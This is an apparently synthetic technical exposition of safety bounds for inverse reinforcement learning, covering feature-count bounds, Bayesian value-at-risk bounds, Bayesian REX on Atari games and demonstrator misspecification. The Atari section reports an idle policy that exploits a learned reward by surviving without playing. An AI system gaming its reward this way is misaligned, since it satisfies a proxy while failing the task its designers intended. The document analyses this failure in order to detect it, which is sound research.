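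If the operator chose well in demonstrating the long route, b must be at least as large as a. A policy that takes the short route has a loss of 2b − 2a. This loss is 2 when a = 1 and b = 2, and 20 when a = 10 and b = 20, although the long route is best in both cases. The demonstration therefore cannot limit the loss until the engineer fixes a scale, usually by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. With a + b = 1, the loss of the short route is 4b − 2, which lies between 0 and 2.

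Many rewards still fit the demonstration after the scale is fixed. Every b between 0.5 and 1 fits it equally well, and the loss of the short route could be anything from 0 to 2.

The same happens in general. Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 exactly which rewards make a demonstrated policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents it, a policy that takes action a₁ in every state is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

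$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0.$$

Here R lists the reward of each state, and each matrix P contains the transition probabilities for one action. Multiplying R by the inverse matrix gives the value of each state under the demonstrated policy. The condition therefore means that no other action leads to states with higher value, on average, than the demonstrated action does. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies it.

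Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step, where Φ can be any function of the state. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, because the additions cancel along the run, so all policy losses stay the same. Ambiguity is harmful when rewards agree on the best policy but disagree on how bad the alternatives are, as with the laptop.

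### Bounds from matching features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a guarantee that does not require identifying the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with each feature between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights summing to at most 1. The expected return is then

$$V^\pi_R=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

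The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature counts, the discounted totals of each feature over a run. For the mug, they could be the time taken and the time above the laptop. If the policy's feature counts are close to those of the demonstrator, μ_E, its return is close to the demonstrator's for every permitted set of weights:

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2.$$

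Their algorithm looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then trains a policy for those weights and repeats until the margin is small.

The demonstrator's true feature counts are unknown, so the program averages them over m demonstrations. Each count lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all k features, in both directions, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the demonstrations, every average is within

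$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true value. For 8 features, gamma at 0.9 and 95% confidence, this margin is about 17 divided by √m.

Two more steps in the proof make the bound much looser. Converting the error per feature into a distance between vectors multiplies it by √k, and reserving half of the permitted error for the algorithm's own inaccuracy doubles it. The final guarantee is

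$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2k\ln(2k/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Four years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst. Their analysis replaces the factor √k with a constant:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2k/\delta)}{m}}.$$

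This is tighter than Abbeel and Ng's bound only when there are more than nine features.

These bounds are loose. If exactly one of the eight features is active at each step, the best and worst possible rewards for a step differ by at most 1, so with gamma at 0.9 no policy loss can exceed 10.

| Bound, at 95% confidence | Value after one demonstration | Demonstrations needed to get below 10 | Demonstrations needed to reach 1 |
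|---|---|---|---|
| Margin for each feature | 17 | 3 | about 290 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 96 | 93 | about 9,200 |
| Syed and Schapire | 102 | 104 | about 10,400 |

The first row applies to a policy whose feature counts equal the demonstrators' average. For any other policy, the engineer adds the largest difference between the two sets of counts. This bound holds even if the engineer trained the policy on the same demonstrations, because the inequality concerns only the demonstrator's feature counts. Much of the older bounds' data requirement therefore comes from their proofs, which must also guarantee that an algorithm finds a good policy.

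All three bounds compare the policy with the demonstrator, not with the best policy. If the demonstrator's loss is 0.5, the engineer has to add 0.5 to each bound to get a bound on the policy's loss. Syed and Schapire's learner can outperform the demonstrator if the engineer knows which features are good and which are bad, because a policy with more of every good feature is better whatever the weights.

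The bounds also depend on how well the features can represent the true reward. In Syed and Schapire's analysis, if the closest weighted sum of the features differs from the true reward by up to 0.01, the guarantee worsens by 0.2 when the discount factor gamma is 0.9.

In practice, the algorithms perform far better than the bounds guarantee. Abbeel and Ng's program reproduced five driving styles in a simulator, including deliberately hitting other cars, from two minutes of demonstration each. With one demonstration and 15 features, their formula gives a vacuous bound for any discount factor.

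### The worst-case feature-count bound

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a simpler bound to serve as a baseline for their own method. Let d be the demonstrator's feature counts minus the policy's. An adversary who wants to make the policy look as bad as possible, with absolute weights summing to 1, puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference:

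$$\max_{\|w\|_1=1}w\cdot d=\|d\|_\infty.$$

If the differences are 0.3, −1.2 and 0.5, the worst-case loss is 1.2. Abbeel and Ng's distance between the vectors would be 1.33.

The calculation needs only the demonstrations' average feature counts and the policy's feature counts. The result is guaranteed to bound policy loss only if the demonstrator is optimal and the demonstrator's feature counts are known exactly. Brown and Niekum use averages from a few demonstrations without adding a margin, so their version has no stated confidence level.

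Its main weakness is that it ignores what the demonstrations reveal about the reward. In the mug example, the adversary may assume that the operator likes holding mugs above laptops, even though the operator just took a longer route to avoid doing so.

### A distribution over rewards

Brown and Niekum's own method starts from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007. It assigns a probability to each reward function according to how well the reward explains the demonstrated actions. To do this, it needs a model of how people choose actions. The standard model is a softmax:

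$$\Pr(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\,cQ^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\,cQ^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

Q* is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The confidence parameter c expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At c = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and mistakes become rarer as c grows. The likelihood of a reward function is the product of the probabilities of all demonstrated actions under that reward. The posterior is proportional to this likelihood times a prior, which Brown and Niekum take to be uniform.

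In the mug example, the operator makes one choice, and the two routes differ in value by 4b − 2. The likelihood of the long route is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-c(4b-2)}}.$$

Suppose every b between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and c is 5. After one demonstration of the long route, there is about a 7% probability that b is below 0.5, which would make the short route better. The 0.95 value at risk, which is the loss exceeded with 5% posterior probability, is 1.90 for a policy that takes the short route and 0.09 for one that takes the long route. The worst-case feature-count bound for the long route is 0 because it assumes that the operator is right.

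The value at risk of the long route depends heavily on c. It rises to 1.37 when c is 1, because the operator could easily have chosen the wrong route, and is 0 when c is 50.

A realistic reward has too many weights for this direct calculation, so Brown and Niekum draw samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC):

1. Start with some set of weights whose absolute values sum to 1.
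2. Change the weights slightly, keeping the sum at 1.
3. Solve the task for the new weights, which gives Q*, and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
4. Move to the new weights if they are more likely. If they are less likely, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the likelihoods, and otherwise stay.
5. Repeat the last three steps 10,000 times. Discard the first 100 sets of weights, which still depend on the starting point, and keep every twentieth set after that.

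This leaves 495 sets of weights. For each set, the program computes the evaluation policy's loss relative to the best policy for those weights. The method works with incomplete demonstrations and isolated state-action pairs, whereas the feature-count bounds require whole runs. The evaluation policy can come from any source, including a hand-written program.

### Choosing which sampled loss to report

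The 495 losses only approximate the posterior, so their own 0.95 quantile might be too low. Each sampled loss has a 95% chance of lying below the true quantile. If the samples are independent, the number below it follows a binomial distribution with a mean of about 470 and a standard deviation of about 4.8. The 470th smallest loss would lie below the true quantile about half the time, so Brown and Niekum report a larger one. With N samples, quantile level α and z the normal quantile for confidence 1 − δ, its position in the sorted list is

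$$k=\left\lceil N\alpha+z\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\right\rceil.$$

For N = 495, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, this is 470.25 + 7.98 − 0.5 = 477.7, which rounds up to 478. The bound is the 478th smallest loss, with 17 sampled losses above it.

The formula uses a normal approximation. An exact binomial calculation gives 93.8% confidence for the 478th value and 96.2% for the 479th, so an engineer who requires at least 95% needs the 479th. Samples from a Markov chain are also correlated, which reduces the confidence further unless the program keeps only samples that are far enough apart in the chain.

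Taking more samples moves the bound closer to the posterior quantile. With 49,500 samples, the formula selects the value 95.2% of the way through the sorted list, compared with 96.6% for 495 samples. More samples can therefore tighten the bound slightly, but they cannot correct a wrong prior or a wrong value of c.

### Results in 200 grid worlds

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random navigation tasks. Each task was a nine-by-nine grid in which every cell had one of eight terrain types, and each type had a randomly drawn reward. Moves went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. The demonstrations followed the best policy for 100 steps. Gamma was 0.9 and c was 100.

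The comparison with Syed and Schapire's bound used an evaluation policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Syed and Schapire believed their sample bound also covers that algorithm.

| Demonstrations | 0.95 value at risk | 0.99 value at risk | Syed and Schapire, as published | Syed and Schapire, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 | 101.9 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 | 45.6 |
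| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 | 34.0 |

The 0.95 bound held in 98% of cases on average, and the other two always held. Brown and Niekum report that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match what theirs achieved with one. This difference fits the "four orders of magnitude" on Niekum's slides.

The last column differs from the published one because the paper's formula gives 101.9, not 142.59, with the stated settings of 8 features, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence. The formula gives exactly 142.59 if γ and δ are both 0.95, but a δ of 0.95 would mean only 5% confidence. With the stated settings, the older bound needs about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94, still four orders of magnitude more than one.

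The meaning of the small numbers is also uncertain. The table's caption presents them as bounds, but the text describes them as average bound errors, meaning the bound minus the true loss. If the text is right, the average bounds are larger than these numbers by the average true loss.

Because each cell has only one type of terrain, the policy loss cannot exceed 10. The published values of the older bound are therefore vacuous until about 204 demonstrations, and the recomputed values until 104. After one demonstration, the new bound of 0.94 is 150 times tighter than the older bound, but this exaggerates its advantage because it is only about ten times tighter than the limit of 10 that the engineer already knew. For a policy that matches the average feature counts, the simple margin for each feature would reach 0.94 with about 330 demonstrations. The Bayesian method therefore reduces the number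 of demonstrations needed by a factor of a few hundred, rather than tens of thousands, compared with the best bound that is easy to compute.

Brown and Niekum also bounded policies they had made worse by changing the best policy's action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. The value-at-risk bounds were often four times tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound. With one demonstration, only the 0.99 bound remained reliable. The 0.90 and 0.95 bounds held less often as the policies got worse, which is a problem because bad policies are the ones an engineer most needs to detect. With nine demonstrations, the bounds held more than 95% of the time, even for the policies with the most wrong actions.

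### Ranking and improving policies

A second experiment used a driving simulator with three highway lanes, an off-road strip on each side and slower traffic. The reward depended on the car's lane and on whether it was hitting another car. The single demonstration lasted 100 steps, changed lanes at random and avoided collisions. Brown and Niekum ranked three policies by their bounds, averaged over 20 repetitions:

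| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature-count bound | 0.95 value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the only safe policy last. The demonstrator used all three lanes while this policy stayed mostly in one, and the worst-case reward puts all its weight on that difference. Collisions are brief, so they change the feature counts less than the choice of lane does. The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly because it takes into account that the demonstrator, who kept avoiding cars, probably wanted to avoid collisions. The simulator had no true reward, so the experiment can test the rankings but not how often the bounds hold.

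The bound can also guide training. In a small grid task, one demonstration showed that red cells were worse than white ones, but not how much worse. The policy for the most likely reward crossed some red cells. Brown and Niekum then changed the policy one state at a time, always making the change that most reduced the 0.99 value at risk. The resulting policy avoided the red cells, which protects against the possibility that they are very bad.

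*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) uses the bound to decide which demonstration to request next. A single demonstration of placing a vase at the centre of a table could mean that the vase belongs in the centre or that it can stand anywhere on the table. The method computes the policy's value at risk from each starting state, asks the person what to do in the riskiest one, and samples the rewards again. It stops when the highest value at risk falls below a threshold. In simulated grids with 48 features, this reduced the policy loss faster than asking where the policy was most uncertain about its actions. A robot also used the method to learn where to put a spoon and a vase.

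Unlike the Clopper-Pearson bound, a posterior quantile stays valid when the engineer stops collecting demonstrations because the result looks good, if the prior and the demonstrator model are correct. The posterior is conditioned on every demonstration so far. This validity does not extend to sampling error, since each new run of the sampler has its own 5% chance of putting the reported value below the true quantile.

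### What each percentage covers

The two kinds of bound in the grid comparison offer different guarantees. Syed and Schapire's bound holds for every reward in the class, with 95% probability over repeated draws of the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum's method uses a quantile level α and a confidence level 1 − δ. The quantile is taken over the posterior on rewards, so it depends on the prior and the softmax model. The confidence level accounts only for the sampler's randomness.

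The bound means that, with 95% confidence over the sampler's draws, at least 95% of the posterior probability is on losses of at most 0.94. It is not a 95% guarantee for the person who gave the demonstration.

In the mug example, suppose a laptop holds irreplaceable files and the true b is 0.99, so the short route's loss is 1.96. The operator demonstrates the long route, which gives a bound of 1.90. The loss exceeds this bound, and would do so in almost every repetition with this operator. Even 100 identical demonstrations would raise the bound only to 1.95. Averaged over the prior on b, the bound still holds 95% of the time. The worst-case feature-count bound is 2, which holds even for this operator.

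The grid-world experiment could not reveal this problem because Brown and Niekum drew each true reward at random from the same set over which their prior was uniform, and their demonstrators were optimal, which is very nearly what setting c = 100 assumes. Under those conditions, the theory predicts coverage near 95% or above. The experiment confirms that the sampler works and that the posterior is narrow, but it provides little evidence about a real operator with unusual preferences.

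The Bayesian bound needs fewer demonstrations partly because the engineer supplies a prior over rewards and a model of the demonstrator. This may be a good trade, since an engineer who knows that operators want to avoid collisions has little use for a guarantee that also covers rewards for colliding. Brown, Cui and Niekum call the older bounds too loose to use in practice. But the engineer has to be able to defend these assumptions, especially the choice of c.

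### When the demonstrator model is wrong

Brown and Niekum repeated the grid experiment with demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. With c above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. With c at 50, they often fell below the true loss.

The failure follows from the softmax formula. If a random action is worse than the best one by 0.1, the model with c = 50 makes it e⁵, or about 150, times less likely than the best action. The sampler is then more likely to return rewards under which the random action was good. With c = 5, the ratio is only 1.6, so the sampler can still return rewards under which the action was a mistake.

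The implementation may have contributed, because it removes duplicate state-action pairs so that frequently visited states do not dominate the likelihood. A correct action that the demonstrator repeated ten times therefore counts no more than a random action taken once.

A larger c gives a tighter bound, so an engineer has an incentive to set c too high. Brown and Niekum left tuning c to future work. Learning it from the same demonstrations has limits. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to learn both the reward and the demonstrator's behaviour from one data set.

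The failure at c = 50 is consistent with Skalse and Abate's results. They state that the softmax model tolerates any error in c, in the sense that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. The softmax depends only on c multiplied by the reward, so a change in the inferred reward's scale can compensate for the error. Brown and Niekum fix the scale, so the reward can't compensate in this way.

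Suppose the true c for the mug operator is 2 and the short route's true loss is 1. Over many demonstrations, the operator then takes the long route 88% of the time. An engineer who assumes c = 5 infers a loss of 2/5 = 0.4. This ranks the two routes correctly but underestimates the loss by 60%, and further demonstrations only concentrate the posterior more tightly around the wrong value.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes exactly which errors in the demonstrator model leave the inferred best policies correct. With the softmax model, they remain correct if the demonstrator gives every action some chance and takes the best ones most often. This helps with training a policy but not with bounding its loss, which depends on how much worse its actions are than the best ones.

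Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor can produce a very different inferred reward. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.90 behaves the same whether or not the reward contains the shaping term 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the engineer assumes 0.91, the term no longer cancels completely and leaves a remainder of size 0.01Φ(s′). Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward. They prove similar results for small errors in the transition probabilities and in the observed policy. Errors in the observed policy matter because a handful of demonstrations never reveals the policy exactly.

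These are worst cases over all reward functions. A reward with eight normalised weights leaves much less room for a huge shaping term, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results. The restriction helps only if the true reward is in the restricted class, and the demonstrations cannot fully confirm that it is.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for typical errors. They first show that, with continuous actions, a demonstrator can differ very slightly from the model at every state and still cause an error in the reward weights larger than half the maximum. But such a demonstrator has to deviate at precisely the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, with constant κ, they prove

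$$\mathrm{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the expected squared error of the inferred weights. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the true demonstrator π* differs from the model π̃, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. Halving this divergence halves the limit on the error. Small divergences did not cause large errors in experiments on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with human data.

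The condition roughly requires that an action that becomes less attractive as a weight increases never becomes attractive again. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation task that violates it. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. The result also concerns a single best estimate of the weights, so it does not show how far a posterior quantile of the loss would move.

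Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all the common models of demonstrators are too simple for human behaviour. Hong and colleagues mention robot-arm operators who act badly because they don't know the controls, which can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a softmax demonstrator harmed the inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who plans only four steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward because the larger one is beyond that range. If the program assumes the person is far-sighted, it infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

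None of these studies provides a correction that an engineer could add to the value at risk. In practice, an engineer can choose a low c, repeat the calculation for several values of c and report the largest bound, or test the demonstrator model on people whose goals are known.

### What 10,000 solutions cost

The value-at-risk calculation takes very little computation once the posterior samples exist. The program already has the best policy's return for each set of weights. The evaluation policy's return is w·μ(π), so the program computes the feature counts μ(π) once and reuses them for all 495 sets. Bounding a second policy requires one more set of feature counts.

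Brown, Cui and Niekum report that choosing the next query took 0.01 seconds in their grids, compared with 866 seconds for an earlier method. Choosing a state at random took 0.0015 seconds, so these times evidently exclude sampling the rewards.

Sampling takes most of the computation. Solving the task once in a grid of 81 cells takes a fraction of a second, and the program can start from the previous solution, which is usually nearly right after a small change in the weights. For a robot arm with camera images, 10,000 solutions would take 417 days even at an optimistic one hour each. Running separate chains on several machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation, and every chain needs its own initial steps before its samples stop depending on where it started.

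The feature-count bounds can be computed for an existing policy without solving the task, but guaranteeing that the learning algorithm will find a good policy requires solving it repeatedly. With eight features and gamma at 0.9, Syed and Schapire's formula requires about 9,600 iterations to guarantee a loss within 0.94 of the demonstrator, and each iteration solves the task once. Measured by the number of solutions, this older guarantee takes about as much computation as the Bayesian one and far more demonstrations.

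Whether the Bayesian bound saves time depends on how long each solution takes. Suppose the grid-world numbers applied to the mug arm and each demonstration took two minutes. The 11,800 demonstrations for Syed and Schapire's bound would take 393 hours, and the 330 for the simple margin would take 11 hours. The Bayesian bound's ten thousand solutions would take less than 393 hours only if each finished in under 2.4 minutes, and less than 11 hours only if each finished in under 4 seconds. Computer time is cheaper than an operator's time, so an engineer might accept slower solutions. But at an hour per solution, collecting thousands of demonstrations would be faster than computing a bound from one demonstration.

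## Making reward inference cheap enough for complex tasks

Bayesian reward inference is slow because its softmax likelihood requires solving the task again for every candidate reward. Brown and colleagues' Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) avoids this step by learning from ranked demonstrations. A reward function fits a ranking well if it gives higher returns to the higher-ranked demonstrations, and checking this takes only simple arithmetic.

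### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Suppose an operator records the mug task twice. Both recordings end with the mug in the rack, but the short route passes over the laptop for two seconds and the long route avoids it. The operator prefers the long route. The reward has one weight for placing the mug and one for the number of seconds above the laptop, and the squares of the weights sum to 1.

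Bayesian REX uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. The probability that a person prefers demonstration j to demonstration i is

$$\Pr(j\succ i\mid w)=\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_j}}{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_i}+e^{\beta\,w\cdot\Phi_j}}.$$

Here w is the vector of reward weights, Φ is the vector of a demonstration's feature totals, and β represents how reliable the preferences are. The feature totals are (1, 0) for the long route and (1, 2) for the short one. With β at 1, the weights (0.6, −0.8) give the operator's choice of the long route a probability of 0.83. The weights (0.96, 0.28), which reward time above the laptop, give it a probability of 0.36. This one preference therefore increases the plausibility of the first set of weights relative to the second by a factor of 2.3.

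The likelihood of a set of weights is the product of these probabilities over all ranked pairs. The sampler takes the same kind of random walk as before, but it doesn't need a model of the task or any further robot runs.

Brown and Niekum (2019) explain in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an earlier version of the work, why they changed the likelihood instead of speeding up the solver. Markov chain steps must run one after another, so even a much faster solver would delay each of thousands of steps. Methods that reuse earlier solutions without further training give only loose bounds on performance, which makes the likelihood ratios inaccurate.

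### The work per step

An engineer can list the features of the mug task by hand, but when a policy acts on camera images, a neural network has to extract the features. Brown and colleagues train a network to summarise recent images as 64 numerical features. The network learns to predict the action taken between two moments, the features that follow an action, the time between two moments, and which of two demonstrations ranks higher. It also learns to reconstruct the original image. They then freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 features.

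With frozen features, a program can add up each demonstration's features once and reuse the totals for every candidate reward. For 12 demonstrations of 1,500 steps each, the savings are large:

| Method | Work for each candidate reward |
|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | solve the task: over 10 hours on a graphics processor |
| Ranked demonstrations, whole network variable | 18,000 passes through the network, or roughly 90 billion multiplications |
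| Ranked demonstrations, frozen features | 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications |

The last method also compares the returns of each ranked pair, and 12 fully ranked demonstrations provide 66 pairs. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a personal laptop without a graphics processor, or 3 milliseconds per sample. At ten hours per sample, Bayesian IRL would take 114 years to generate the same number. The five minutes do not include training the feature network or running the policy being evaluated.

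### From sampled weights to a bound

Under any set of weights, a policy's expected return is w·Φ_π, where Φ_π contains its average feature totals. Suppose a fast policy always places the mug and spends half a second above the laptop on average. A careful policy never passes above the laptop but succeeds in only 80% of runs. Their feature totals are (1, 0.5) and (0.8, 0). Four sampled sets of weights give these returns:

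| Sampled weights | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| (1.00, 0.00) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| (0.80, −0.60) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| (0.60, −0.80) | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Lowest | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The fast policy has the higher average, but the careful policy does much better under the least favourable weights. With four samples, the lowest return is a crude 75% lower bound, since three quarters of the samples lie above it.

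Brown and colleagues ran the sampler for 200,000 steps, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth sample from the rest. This left 9,750 sets of weights, so the 95% bound is roughly the 488th lowest return. Unlike the earlier value-at-risk method, theirs does not correct for the sampler's randomness. If the samples were independent, the correction would be small. Using the 452nd lowest return instead would be enough for 95% confidence that the bound does not exceed the true posterior quantile.

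Their bound also treats the feature totals as exact, although they are estimated from 100 runs of the policy. On the mug arm, 100 runs would take over three hours, and their results could also be used to compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on the success rate. The reward posterior is useful when something besides success matters, such as the risk to the laptop.

### Results on five Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained policies. They ranked the demonstrations by the true game score, which they hid from the learning program. In every game, policies trained on the average sampled reward scored higher than the best demonstration.

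To test the bounds, they saved four policies, A to D, at successive stages of training on the true score. They also evaluated an idle policy that never acts, because a learned reward that pays a little for every step could favour staying alive over playing. The true scores rise from A to D in every game, and the idle policy always scores 0. The 95% lower bounds were:

| Game | A | B | C | D | Idle |
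|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 31.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 48.2 | 52.0 | 135.8 | 192.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 10.8 | 24.1 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 | 48.7 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 3.8 |

The bounds rank the four trained policies correctly except for C and D in Seaquest, whose true scores differ by less than 2%. The bounds are in units of the learned reward, not game points, so the experiment can test rankings but not coverage.

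In Beam Rider, a lower bound exposed an idle policy that exploited the learned reward. The policy survived for 99,994 steps, until the emulator stopped the game. Its average return over the sampled rewards was 102.5, well above policy D's 57.6, though it averaged only about 0.001 per step. Idling was good under some sampled rewards and bad under others, and over so many steps this difference produced a very low bound.

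In Seaquest, nearly all the sampled reward functions gave idling a slightly positive reward, and the idle policy's bound was far higher than the others. A posterior quantile cannot reveal an error that the samples share. Adding one ranked demonstration of 3,000 idle steps lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2, but someone first had to suspect that policy and watch it.

The Breakout bound was too low for a very good policy. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401, but its bound was −370.2. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so the rankings contained little information about play that skilled. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked run of this policy and one of the idle policy, the bounds changed to 289.1 for the trained policy and −13.5 for the idle one.

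The correct rankings of A to D are weaker evidence than they appear, because better policies usually survive longer. Counting steps alone would rank the four policies correctly in three of the five games. Demonstrations of equal length are a better test. One researcher played Beam Rider for 1,000 steps in four ways: well, badly, while pretending to play, and while seeking enemy bullets. The bounds ranked all four correctly. In Space Invaders, hiding without shooting had a higher bound than shooting some of the aliens until the researchers compared only the first 600 steps.

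A further Beam Rider test is more worrying for anyone who trains a policy on the learned reward and then bounds its performance with the same posterior. Over 2,000 steps, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 649 and had a bound of 38.1, while a policy trained on the true score reached 2,135 but had a bound of only 19.5. A third policy, which dodged back and forth without scoring, did get the lowest bound.

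### Ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues also tried two common ways to estimate a neural network's uncertainty without sampling a posterior. The first was to train an ensemble of five networks from different starting points and measure how much they disagreed. The second, Monte Carlo dropout, was to randomly switch off parts of one network and measure how much its predictions changed. For this, the researchers used 50 random patterns, each switching off about half of the final layer.

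The published tables give the following counts for the 95% lower bounds:

| Method | Games with A to D in the correct order | Games with the idle policy below all four |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX, original demonstrations | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The ensemble always identified the idle policy as poor, but in Breakout it ranked the trained policies in reverse order. Dropout ranked the trained policies correctly but often rated the idle policy too highly. In Seaquest, dropout gave the idle policy a bound of 10,478.5, compared with 214.2 for policy D.

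The quantiles from both alternatives mix uncertainty about the reward with variation between individual runs, so they are uncertainty estimates, not bounds on expected return. Brown and colleagues also cite Osband's objection that dropout's uncertainty does not shrink to zero as data accumulate.

### What the faster method gives up

Bayesian REX needs preference labels, and a few ranked demonstrations can contain much less information than a few optimal ones. Brown and colleagues measured this on 100 random grid worlds small enough for Bayesian IRL. They trained a policy on each method's average reward and computed its policy loss:

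| Demonstrations | Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | Bayesian REX, ranked random runs | Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations ranked above random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.044 | 1.779 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.421 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.040 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.034 |

With ten or more demonstrations, ranked random runs were as informative as optimal demonstrations. This makes the method attractive when nobody can perform the task well but people can tell which attempts are better. With only two demonstrations, however, Bayesian IRL used the data far more efficiently.

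The bound also depends on the learned features. If the features omit the laptop, no set of weights can penalise passing above it, and the posterior may be narrow and wrong. In Beam Rider, policies trained on the learned reward scored over 5,000 when the network's training included the ranking task, but below 200 without it. However, the ranking task uses the same preferences that the sampler uses later, and counting them twice can make the posterior too narrow.

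Bayesian REX bounds a policy's return under plausible rewards, but not the gap between that return and the best policy's. Computing the gap would require the best return for every sampled reward, and finding those returns would again require a solver. Comparing two known policies still takes little computation, because the difference in their returns is w·(Φ_new − Φ_old). An engineer can therefore bound the improvement over the current policy without knowing the best policy's return.

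Brown and colleagues state that their safety bounds require good feature training, a Markov chain that explores the posterior quickly, and accurate preferences. The Atari experiments met the last requirement because the rankings came from the true scores. The researchers left it to future work to detect when the network has missed a relevant feature.

### Deciding when a robot has seen enough

A bound can also tell an operator when to stop giving demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to Bayesian IRL and bound the policy loss as a share of the gap between the best policy and a random one:

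$$\frac{V^*_R-V^\pi_R}{V^*_R-V^{\text{random}}_R}.$$

The ratio is 0 for the best policy and 1 for a policy no better than random. Multiplying the reward by ten does not change the ratio, so an operator can choose a threshold without knowing the reward's scale. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot stops asking for demonstrations when the ratio's 0.95 value at risk is at most 0.3. The method accounts for sampling error with an exact binomial calculation.

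In simulated grid and driving tasks, the method's decisions about when to stop collecting demonstrations were nearly always correct. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that checks the policy against held-out demonstrations. A rule that stops when the policy no longer changes needed somewhat fewer demonstrations than the method did, but was much less accurate. Abbeel and Ng's bound would require about 65,000 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.5 and 1.6 million for 0.1.

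Trinh and colleagues also tested the method with 11 people who gave demonstrations through an online interface:

| | Value-at-risk bound | Policy stops changing | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of grid states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of driving states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Average rating, grid | 4.31 of 5 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
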